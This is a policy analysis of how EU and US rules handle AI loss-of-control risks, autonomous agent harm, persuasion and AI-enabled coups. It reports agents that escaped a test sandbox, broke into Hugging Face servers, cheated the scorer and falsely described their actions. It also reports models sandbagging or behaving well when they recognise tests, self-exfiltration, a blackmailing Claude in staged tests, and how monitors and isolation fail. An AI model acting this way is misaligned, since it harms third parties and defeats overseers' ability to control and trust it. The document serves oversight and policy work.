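Testers can check whether a model can help make a nerve agent by removing its safeguards and trying hard to get an answer. It is harder to check whether a model would act against its developer, because a model that recognises a test may behave well for that reason alone. A model may also do badly on purpose in a test of its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging.

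As an invented example, suppose that one in ten new models has a dangerous tendency. A test detects it 90% of the time unless the model recognises the test, in which case the model always passes. Safe models also always pass. If dangerous models never recognise the test, about 1% of the models that pass are dangerous. If they recognise it half the time, the figure is almost 6%. If they always recognise it, the figure is 10%, the same as before testing. Repeating the test helps only if the model fails to recognise some of the repeats.

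OpenAI recommends that developers track whether models recognise tests and that they set thresholds at which work must stop, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Testers can also read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, but OpenAI has found that monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

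The Code addresses this better than any other text. Its definition of deception includes a model underperforming when it detects that it is being evaluated. Signatories must use state-of-the-art techniques to minimise deception during evaluations, and give testers access to chains of thought and, where appropriate, to the model's internal activity. They must also report the limits of their safeguards, such as when training against bad behaviour makes later instances harder to identify. Providers should also tell the AI Office about changes such as a model's reasoning becoming less legible to humans.

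However, to get past deception, the Code suggests more computing time, better tools, prompting and extra training. These draw out hidden skills but do much less to show how a capable model would behave if it believed nobody was testing it. The lighter tests during development also don't have to follow the appendix that contains the duty to minimise deception. A developer could therefore rely on tests with no protection against deception for most of the time when only its own staff use the model.

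SB 53 sets no standard for tests. It requires developers to report a model that deceives them, except when the deception occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it. This exception is reasonable, since otherwise careful testers would file the most reports. It shouldn't cover sandbagging in an ordinary biology test, because nobody designed that test to provoke deception. But the 15-day reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, so it never begins for a deception that goes undetected.

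### The model as an insider

The Code extends the idea of an insider threat from employees to AI models. Its definition includes hostile operations by models and names self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own parameters out of secure storage. Models are included because they may have the same access as an engineer.

Some of the Code's measures against insiders, such as background checks, make sense only for people. The measures that apply to models include sandboxes (closed environments, such as virtual machines, in which the model can run code without reaching anything else) and checks of training data for tampering. Signatories may use other measures if they achieve the same objective.

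Isolation is necessary, but the Code treats it mainly as a way to keep a model's parameters from getting out. A model can do damage through a network connection even if its parameters stay in place. OpenAI went further after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) concludes that frontier training should have no live internet access and describes cutting entire computing clusters off from the internet. OpenAI also uses teams of its strongest models to look for ways out. It no longer relies on sandboxes alone, and monitors all internal deployments that use tools.

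The exemption for models weaker than a downloadable one makes sense for theft, but it also lifts the isolation measures and the checks for sabotage. Letting a weaker model tamper with the training of its successor is no safer when a better model can be downloaded. The EU could fix this by limiting the exemption to measures against theft. Until it does, a developer of such a model has to isolate it only if the separate safety commitment requires it.

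### Why fines come too late

Fines deter a company only if it expects to pay them, and no court will be able to collect them after a strict loss of control. Even the damage from a bounded loss could exceed the developer's assets. A company worth $100 billion that risks causing $1 trillion of damage stands to lose at most a tenth of the cost, so it has too little reason to be careful.

Penalties work better when they apply to a missed precaution, as California's do when a large developer breaks its own framework. But California's penalties are modest. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, since the law defines large developers as those with revenues above $500 million a year.

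Reporting deadlines matter more for bounded losses, where a quick warning could help others contain the damage. If a model copied its own parameters to an outside server and nobody was hurt, a signatory of the Code would have to report it within five days of learning of it. SB 53's rule on stolen or copied parameters would not apply, because it requires a death or bodily injury. Under SB 53, the developer would have to report the event only if it also met the test for deception or caused another listed harm. California therefore learns least about escapes that have not yet done damage, when there may still be time to act.

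### Safety cases before training continues

Apart from stop orders, the best-timed obligations are those a developer has to meet before each new step. One candidate is the safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The method comes from safety-critical industries. It reverses the usual burden of proof, because the developer has to show why continuing is safe rather than just point to the absence of known problems.

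In August 2026 OpenAI was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until it had more evidence of alignment, meaning that the model acts as its developers intend, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. On 29 September it proposed guidelines for such training. The guidelines describe safety cases as an "aspirational north star", as quoted in The Indian Express, and OpenAI admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult. The September proposal therefore set out a goal and some practices, but did not yet bind even OpenAI. By November OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from training to internal use or from internal use to release.

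A safety case for a large training run would have to show that the training isn't rewarding bad behaviour, that a model which tried to escape would fail, and that staff would notice and stop the run. The September guidelines include practices for each. Developers should remove tasks that reward cheating, and keep the automatic graders from seeing the model's reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide its intentions. They should use models from the run to attack their own sandboxes. They should also keep tamper-proof records of what agents did, and have a live monitor that can pause a run and alert someone on call.

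The protection this gives depends on whether the layers fail independently. If each of the three fails one time in ten, independently of the others, all of them fail together one time in 1,000. If whatever breaks the sandbox also disables the monitor, the figure is one in 100. In that case, a safety case that assumed independence without checking it would understate the risk by a factor of ten.

The Code already contains something close to a safety case. In its report to the AI Office, a signatory must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. However, this report is due at release. Requiring it before the largest training runs, and again before wide internal use, would match the threat much better. OpenAI's September guidelines would not meet that requirement alone, because they cover only reinforcement learning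 and exclude both internal and external deployment. Insiders also judge the decisions made under the guidelines. OpenAI's own advisory group may review them, overseen by a committee of its foundation's board. A legal requirement could add an independent reviewer.

Competition is a reason to apply such a duty to all developers. On 30 November, OpenAI proposed industry-wide capability limits that developers could pass only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor the model. A News reports that the company cited the competitive disadvantage of its own pause. According to InfoCom, the proposal does not settle how the limits would be enforced.

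### Are the tests too contrived?

Sceptics doubt that this threat warrants so much regulation. Much of the evidence comes from staged scenarios, in which researchers give a model a goal, obstruct it and leave a harmful workaround available. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail when its assigned goal conflicted with the fictional company's direction. A model trained on thousands of thrillers may just be continuing the scenario as a thriller would. Such tests show that the behaviour is possible, but not how often it would occur in a real workplace.

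The study by Huang and colleagues has the same limitation. Both the scores and the failures they predict come from artificial tests, so a high correlation shows only that one set of simulations predicts another. The monitor was GPT-4.1, which is much weaker than the systems a developer could use today, and a stronger monitor might have caught more. Each scenario also combined a motive, a capability and a way of avoiding detection, which in effect told the models how to misbehave.

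One reply to the objection that these tests are artificial is that nobody can safely observe a real loss of control. Car makers stage crashes rather than wait for fatal accidents, and the staged crashes are useful as long as nobody treats them as a measure of how often accidents happen. Artificial tests can also understate the risk, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use.

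Some of the evidence for loss-of-control risk no longer comes from staged tests. OpenAI paused access to its long-running model after it took unwanted actions while staff were using it for actual work. When engineers replayed some of those situations with new safeguards, the monitoring caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones it missed to be low in severity. The break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 are further evidence from outside the laboratory, though they began in evaluations.

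These cases don't establish everything the worried side believes. In OpenAI's account, people noticed the behaviour, paused the model and changed it, so they kept control in the Code's sense. On Apollo's scale, the cases were deviations. They justify duties to monitor internal use, isolate models and report escapes, all of which cost little compared with a frontier training run. The argument for more expensive measures, such as delaying a run for months, still depends on a forecast that deviations will become impossible to contain as models improve. Staged tests can make that forecast more or less plausible, but they can't establish its probability.

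## Harm by AI agents that nobody told to do it

The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had been given a fairly ordinary assignment by OpenAI, which was to solve hacking problems inside a closed test environment. Nobody at the company wanted them to attack anyone, so the episode was not misuse, in which a person intends the harm. It also does not meet the Code's definition of loss of control, because OpenAI could shut the agents down and did so soon after its staff realised what was happening.

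Autonomous harm is harm done by an AI agent that nobody told to do it, whether or not people can still stop the agent. In practice, the boundary with loss of control is blurred. From 8 to 19 July, OpenAI could have stopped the agents but didn't know it had a reason to. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI counts the episode among "loss-of-control incidents", according to Mission Local. Whichever label applies, noticing early is very important while people can still stop an agent.

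### From an ordinary task to an injured stranger

Suppose a furniture company tells an agent to collect its unpaid bills, and gives it the customer list and an email account. Polite reminders get nowhere with some customers. Messages that falsely threaten them with prosecution work much better, so the agent sends 4,000 of those over a weekend, when nobody at the company is reading the outbox. (The example is invented.)

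This kind of harm can occur when an agent has a goal, a set of tools and little supervision. The agent pursues the goal in a harmful way, and a third party gets hurt. The company could have prevented this by letting the agent draft emails but not send them, or by having someone read a sample of the emails on Saturday.

Checks on the customer's identity would not have helped, because the furniture company is honest. Training the model to refuse harmful requests helps only if the model also avoids harmful steps that nobody requested. The agents' written reasoning from July shows that many recognised the attack as outside the scope of their task and joined it anyway.

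### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 problems that measure how well a model can find and use security flaws. It had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. The set included 198 problems that none of its models had ever solved, some of which may have no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the problems the agents discussed with one another during the incident came from those 198.

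In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what the agents did. The three investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and between 8 and 13 July they sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 took part in the attack. Most ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, accounted for about 5% of the activity.

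In July, OpenAI first described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's answers. Wijk and colleagues conclude from later evidence that its main purpose was to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Most of the agents had already cheated to get an answer they could submit, but they expected the scorer to check how they had got it. It made no such check, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

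The agents did real but limited damage to Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for several internal services. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one server process to having administrator-level access in several parts of the network. They also copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. In a July update to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had used accounts on four other online services. An OpenAI representative told California legislators in August that the company had found no evidence of broad access to Hugging Face's customer data. Nobody died, and no injuries have been reported.

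Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's research network led its staff to the agents, and on 20 July they linked that activity to the intrusion. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

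OpenAI could have found out much earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, security staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, they found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. They rebuilt the service, but the leaders handling the response did not know about the message board, and testing resumed on 7 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

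The outside evidence covers only part of this. The three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, unpaid. They had about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from 7 to 13 July, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. In his own summary, Greenblatt (2026) says the agreement excluded several topics, including how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how well the company investigated. The account of the missed warnings therefore comes from OpenAI alone. It is more believable because it is unflattering to the company, but nobody independent has checked whether it is complete.

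### Other cases in 2026

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 logs of its own tests and found three cases in which Claude models had got into the systems of real organisations. Claude had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but an outside firm running the tests had left a connection open. The real organisations had names similar to those of the fictional targets. Kyla Guru of Anthropic described the cases at a legislative hearing on 10 August, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026).

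Meta has disclosed that its systems also gained unauthorised access to outside organisations, Mission Local reports. In July, before that disclosure, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* noted that Google DeepMind, Meta and several other developers had reported no such events, but that this didn't mean there had been none. Reuters has linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed.

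All the cases with a published explanation come from tests, but this may reflect where developers keep detailed logs more than where agents do harm. If an agent at the furniture company did harm, the evidence would be in an outbox that no AI developer sees.

### What a developer has to report, and when

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). There are four kinds:

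- Someone gets unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk, as the act defines it, materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior".

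New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same four kinds but allows much less time. The Code sets its deadlines by type of harm.

| Rule | Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Any of the four kinds | 15 days |
| California SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Any of the four kinds | 72 hours |
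| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the escape of model weights | 5 days |
| EU Code | Death of a person | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The Code allows ten days to report a death but only five to report a breach, probably because a breach can still be spreading while the developer writes the report, whereas establishing that a model contributed to a death can take some time. After the first report, the Code requires updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

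California's 15-day deadline for reporting an incident starts when the developer discovers it, although an analysis by a California State Assembly committee counted from the incident itself. A developer that doesn't look at its agents' logs may therefore never face the deadline.

### Did anyone have to report the Hugging Face attack?

At the August hearing, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office added that the act is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

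The attack clearly does not fall under three of the four kinds. Nobody was hurt, and nothing made public suggests damage near the $1 billion that would make it a catastrophe under SB 53. The type of conduct does match the act's definition of catastrophic risk, which includes a cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight.

Deception of the developer is the harder case. The law expressly excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception. KQED's explanation is that this covers the evaluation OpenAI was running, but the purpose of ExploitGym is to elicit hacking, so the exclusion should not apply. It certainly can't apply to the events of May, which took place during training.

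A better argument for Cal OES's conclusion is that the agents may not have deceived OpenAI in the relevant sense. Greenblatt writes that more than 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained a false account of what the agent had run. But these falsifications were small trials, and the agents' reasoning shows that they were preparing to fool the scorer and only rarely meant to mislead a person. Fooling the scorer might still count as deceiving the developer, because the scorer belongs to the developer. However, the scorer measures ability, whereas the act refers to "controls or monitoring". Cal OES's reading is defensible on the published facts, though it isn't the only possible one.

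The legislature's own staff seem to have overlooked the question. The California Assembly's background paper for the hearing, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), describes the duty as covering death, bodily injury and damage above $1 billion, but leaves out deception.

No European authority appears to have published a finding, so the answer has to come from the text of the Code, which OpenAI has signed. An attack that gives agents control of another company's servers looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, and the agents also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research network. If OpenAI became aware of its models' involvement on 20 July, a report was due by 25 July.

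The Code probably required OpenAI to file a report, at least about GPT-5.6 Sol. A provider's duties cover the whole life of a model it sells, and although Sol accounted for only 5% of the activity, its agents ran code on a Hugging Face server and published private data. OpenAI could object that the model behind most of the attack was never on the market, but that objection doesn't apply to Sol. A report on Sol alone would have left out most of the attack.

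### Before, during and after

| Rule | Before the attack | During the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish a framework and follow it; send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | No express duty to watch the agents or stop them | No report, in Cal OES's view |
| EU Code | Isolate models so that they can't leak their own weights; continue only if the risks are acceptable | Reconsider if the reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold | Report within 5 days, probably |
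| New York RAISE Act | Not in force | Not in force | Not in force; with the same four kinds, probably no report |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Keep the ability to shut models down; yearly outside audit | Shutdown available but not automatic | Report within 72 hours, probably |

The duties that applied before the attack are mostly about documents. OpenAI had to describe how it managed the risk that a model would get round its oversight, and then do what it had described. If it did not, the state can seek a penalty, and Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation of the attack. The regular summaries would not necessarily have helped, because they cover only assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, and an alert that someone reviewed and dismissed is not an assessment.

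American law required almost nothing specific while the attack was under way, when a duty could have done the most good. On paper, the Code requires more. A signatory must stop and reconsider when its grounds for accepting a risk fail, and those grounds had arguably failed by 5 July, when agents controlled an internal service. But the Code leaves that judgement to the signatory, and the relevant people at OpenAI lacked many of the facts.

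A stricter rule for testing would also have a drawback, because it could discourage useful tests. Developers run these tests with safeguards off to find out what a model can do, which the laws are meant to encourage. John Lindsay of OpenAI told the legislators that the lesson was "safer testing and stronger defense, not less testing". He has an obvious interest in saying so, but he is right that a developer that stopped testing would only discover the same abilities later, when customers were already using the model. Anthropic has taken a reasonable middle course. It now runs only tests without open internet access, and plans to have monitoring in place before it resumes the others.

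### Waiting for injury, or counting near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. California's reporting duty excludes near misses, except those the deception rule covers.

Earlier bills took the opposite approach. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours of any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm in one of several listed ways. These included a model acting autonomously in a way that no user had requested and a critical failure of the controls on a model. The first version of New York's RAISE Act had nearly the same list. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. He has a reputation to defend, but he is probably right. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", so it would have had trouble arguing that the attack hadn't increased the risk.

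To show what a near-miss rule might have changed, the table counts three of the deadlines in use from each of four dates on which somebody at OpenAI learned something important. The agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July.

| What OpenAI staff learned | Date | 72 hours | 5 days | 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents were using a message board and reaching the internet | About 26 May | 29 May | 31 May | 10 June |
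| Suspicious network activity came from the hacking test | 27 June | 30 June | 2 July | 12 July |
| Agents had taken control of an internal service | 5 July | 8 July | 10 July | 20 July |
| Agents had attacked Hugging Face | 20 July | 23 July | 25 July | 4 August |

In the first three rows, the near misses, seven of the nine deadlines fall before the attack, and the two that come too late are both 15-day deadlines. Fifteen days is very slow for agents that took over much of a network in an afternoon and a night, though it may suit an investigation into a death.

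A report alone wouldn't have stopped the agents. Someone at Cal OES would have had to read it, understand it and call OpenAI within days, and SB 53 gives the office no power to halt a test. Preparing the report would more likely have helped, because a company has to ask its staff what else they have seen before it tells a government that agents have taken over an internal service. One team had seen the message board in May.

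Other developers benefit too. Anthropic found its three cases only because OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look. If other developers had learned in June about the events of May, they could have searched their logs a month or two earlier.

The main objection to counting near misses is their volume. Agents look for shortcuts constantly, and most of what they try is trivial. Lindsay said that OpenAI's outside advisers were working through billions of agent actions from this one episode. If every attempt to open a hidden file were reportable, the serious cases would be hard to find among the rest. If the duty to report begins only when a developer discovers a near miss, developers also have a reason not to look very hard. American aviation partly addresses this second problem. NASA runs a confidential system for reporting near misses, and the regulator waives some penalties for people who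 use it.

The number of reports is manageable if the rule counts only boundaries that an agent has crossed. Developers could be required to report whenever an agent gains unauthorized internet or administrator access, or enters a third party's system, whether or not any harm follows. All three of OpenAI's early warnings would probably qualify, but a failed search for hidden files would not. The Code already requires signatories to re-examine their framework after a near miss that casts doubt on whether their risks are acceptable, but its reporting deadlines apply only to serious incidents.

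OpenAI now wants California to require developers to monitor models in training and evaluation for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's private data, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The word "could" would cover near misses, and compulsory monitoring would fix the problem of reporting deadlines that never start because the developer hasn't discovered the incident. But the proposal as quoted doesn't mention reporting, so it would need a reporting deadline too.

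*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, also argues that California should ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. It treats the act as a way to produce evidence for later policy. By that standard the act failed in the summer of 2026, because the best evidence so far about autonomous harm reached the state through voluntary publication by companies.

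A quick report also can't explain why an agent did what it did. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to establish whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's remedy would work, and METR accepts that this could take weeks or months. Quick reporting and a longer investigation are compatible if the first notice can be short and incomplete, as it can under the Code.

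### Developer, evaluator or deployer?

In the Hugging Face case one company trained the models, ran the test and operated the agents, so it was clear who should have reported. In the Anthropic cases responsibility was split between Anthropic, which wrote the instruction saying that there was no internet access, and its outside evaluator, which left the connection open. SB 53 binds only the developer, so if an evaluator notices that a model has entered a stranger's network, the act doesn't require it to tell the state, or even the developer.

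The firm that deploys an agent is in the same position. The furniture company chose the goal, granted the permissions and had access to the messages the agent sent. The developer may have seen only a stream of requests to write firm letters about debts. Neither SB 53 nor the Code gives the furniture company any duties. The EU's AI Act will require deployers of "high-risk" systems to monitor them and report serious incidents once those rules apply, but an agent that chases unpaid bills would not normally count as high-risk.

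At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said that a person who carries out a cyberattack commits a crime and is liable for it, and asked the companies who should be liable when there may be no human actor. Guru, whose work is technical, left most of the policy to colleagues, but she had said earlier that someone has to decide what an agent can reach, watch it and be accountable for it.

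The developer should be responsible for some of the pathway, but not all of it. It is rich and easy to find, and it knows the model best. Only the developer can change a model's tendency to cheat when a task is impossible, or see that the same behaviour has appeared at 50 customers. But it can't know that a particular customer has given an agent a payment account and left it unsupervised for the weekend. If the developer alone carried the risk, deployers would have little reason to be careful with permissions.

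Leaving it all to the deployer would be worse. A furniture company that deploys a model can't inspect how it was trained, and after an incident the company may not be able to tell whether the model misbehaved or did what the instructions implied. The victim can't be expected to work it out either. Hugging Face has an unusually capable security team, but it had to announce the attack without knowing whose agents had carried it out.

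Each duty is better given to whoever can block the corresponding step in the pathway. The operator, whether a deployer, an evaluator or the developer, should limit the agent's permissions, keep records and be able to stop it. If the agent crosses a boundary, the operator should tell the developer within a day or so. The developer should then report to the authority, because the developer can compare the case with others and warn its other customers. For a small business, this would amount to keeping a log file and sending an email. It would also close the gap in the Anthropic cases, where the firm that had left the connection open had no duty under SB 53 to tell anyone.

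## Manipulation and concentration of power

The obligations discussed so far mostly assume that the developer wants to prevent the harm and that somebody will notice when it happens. Both assumptions can fail when the harm is political. A model can change people's beliefs without visible damage, and the head of an AI company can switch off the safeguards that restrict everyone else. People can also lose influence over their economy and government so slowly that there is never an incident to report.

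### What the Code means by manipulation

Harmful manipulation, one of the Code's four specified risks, means helping someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code lists persuasion, deception and messages tailored to each person as possible methods. The definition emphasises long exchanges and influence that people don't know about or can't reasonably detect.

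The pathway to harm looks much like ordinary politics. Someone who wants to change voters' minds gets an account with a persuasive model and uses it to talk to them. The main defences are the voters' own judgement and the people arguing the other side. Those people are a weak defence if the model is much more persuasive than they are.

### AI against debating champions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes with a randomly assigned human or AI partner, and rated it again. They weren't told whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about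 something non-political.

The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, got about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
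|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

(The last row compares the debaters with the AI models in the coaching experiment, which did slightly better than the AI average used in the other rows.)

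The remaining experiment used real money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity over seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and Claude by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. This ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

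The AI seems to have won mainly by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it tied with the coached debaters. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 under those limits. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants could barely tell when a partner was making things up.

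When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. In addition, the participants were paid volunteers, whereas voters can stop reading a stranger's messages if they find them tiresome. The experiments are strong evidence that AI can out-argue experts in text, but much weaker evidence that it could swing an election. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would have a cumulative effect.

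### Why manipulation is hard to put in tiers

The Code requires a capability tier that the model has not yet reached. This is awkward to apply to manipulation because the leading models have already passed the obvious threshold, "more persuasive than human experts", in text conversation.

A numerical threshold has a different problem, because the tier could depend on the settings of the chat service as much as on the model. If a developer set the threshold at 10 points above the control group, the unrestricted AI would be over it, at about 13 points, while the same models slowed to human speed would be just under it.

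A chatbot's total effect on opinion also depends on how many people it reaches. Moving 10 million people by one point each has ten times the total effect of moving 100,000 people by ten points each. A developer can measure the effect of one conversation before release, but it can only guess how many conversations a campaign will pay for.

Persuasiveness is also not harmful in itself, since the skill that raised money for Save the Children would also work for a fake charity. The Code treats it as harmful when it involves "distortion", and deciding what counts as distortion requires a judgement about truth and fairness. Accuracy may be the best available substitute for that judgement. The Code lets developers add propensities to their tiers, so a tier could combine how persuasive a model is with how often it makes false claims when told to win an argument. This is feasible, since the researchers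 checked claims automatically and found large differences between models. However, an accuracy measure would miss a model that misleads people with carefully selected facts.

### Which duties could reach it

Refusals do little to stop a manipulation campaign, because each request looks like ordinary writing. Monitoring across accounts suits this threat better than filtering single messages, because a developer is more likely to notice 3,000 accounts running the same script. Labels seem to be weak protection. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which telling people a message came from an AI did not make it less persuasive.

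Limits on speed and length removed the AI's advantage in the experiment. But they would hamper a tutor or a customer service agent, and a campaign could avoid them by running an open-weight model. Because audiences can't screen out false claims, a duty of accuracy makes more sense for the companies that build and deploy the persuasive AI. The campaign is probably the best party to regulate, since it knows whom it is targeting and why, though this would have to be done through election law because the Code can't apply to campaigns.

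The Code requires a signatory to give the European AI Office a specification of how it intends its model to behave, including the topics the model should refuse and its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation). If a developer had instructed its model to favour one political party, regulators could look for that instruction in the specification. Incident reports would help much less, because a distorted election isn't a listed incident unless it involves something like a breach of fundamental rights. Even then, the developer has to report it only if it has at least a reasonable suspicion that its model contributed.

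### Why the American laws leave it out

SB 53 gives no reason for omitting manipulation, but its definition of catastrophic risk partly accounts for the omission. The definition covers only deaths, injuries and property losses, so changing someone's mind doesn't count. An unsupervised agent that tricks people out of their savings could qualify, because the statute includes theft by false pretense, but one that manipulates how they vote could not.

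The First Amendment is probably the larger obstacle. It protects political advocacy and a good deal of false speech. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against lying about receiving military medals. A state that ordered developers to make their models less persuasive about politics would face a similar challenge. Such an order would also let elected officials decide which arguments are manipulative, including arguments about themselves.

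This is a strong objection to compulsory refusals but a much weaker one to compulsory testing for persuasion. Companies might argue that having to report test results compels them to speak on a contested subject, but a state could require developers to measure and report how persuasive and how accurate their models are without restricting what anyone says.

### When the dangerous person is in charge

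Persuasive AI can give power to its suppliers as well as its users. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a developer could favor one side of a contest by deciding which positions its models will argue for, even if both sides had equal access to the models. (They also note that cheap persuasion could help small charities compete with rich ones.) In the extreme case, a company's leaders or a government use a model they already control to seize power irreversibly.

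Misuse rules fail here because they rely on refusals and filters that protect the public from users but are set by the developer. A chief executive who wants help with a coup can order a copy of the model with the refusals trained out. Vetting users doesn't help when he approves the list, and securing the weights against theft doesn't stop their owner from using them. A government that takes over the company, or compels it to cooperate, gets the same powers lawfully or at least with police backing.

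AI also weakens an old protection against coups, the need for many people to take part. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) note in *Gradual Disempowerment* that soldiers, police and officials can question or refuse orders, and that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces. If models do this work, a plotter has fewer people to persuade and fewer who might report the plot.

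Refusals still help if the leader can't remove them alone. If the company's normal model refuses to help with a takeover, he has to ask for the unrestricted version. Requiring two departments to approve such requests, and logging them, creates witnesses. But the rule has to bind the chief executive, and a company can repeal its own rules. These measures would also miss a gradual abuse of ordinary powers, such as closer surveillance of a government's critics, because each request could look routine.

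The Code's glossary includes senior management among possible insider threats, but its measures against these threats mostly address theft, sabotage and leaks, and senior management is responsible for carrying them out. The Code lists concentration of power only as an example of a risk for signatories to consider, so a company's leaders can decide that they themselves do not pose a systemic risk.

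### Remedies against a coup

In their 2025 work on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar propose remedies that apply to the people in charge. The comparison with existing rules below is not from their work.

| Remedy | Step it blocks | Closest existing obligation |
|---|---|---|
| Published rules of model behaviour | A leader secretly changing whom the model will help | The Code's model specification, which goes to the AI Office but need not be public in full |
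| Checks for hidden loyalties | A model secretly serving one person | The Code's outside evaluations and checks for tampered training data, neither designed for this |
| Shared internal access | One small group having the strongest model to itself | None in the Code or SB 53 |
| Whistleblower protection | A plot staying secret | SB 53, within limits |

Published rules for a model's behavior would let outsiders check that behavior against what the company promised. To help guard against concentration of power, the rules have to cover the versions the company runs internally, since someone plotting to take power wouldn't use the public one.

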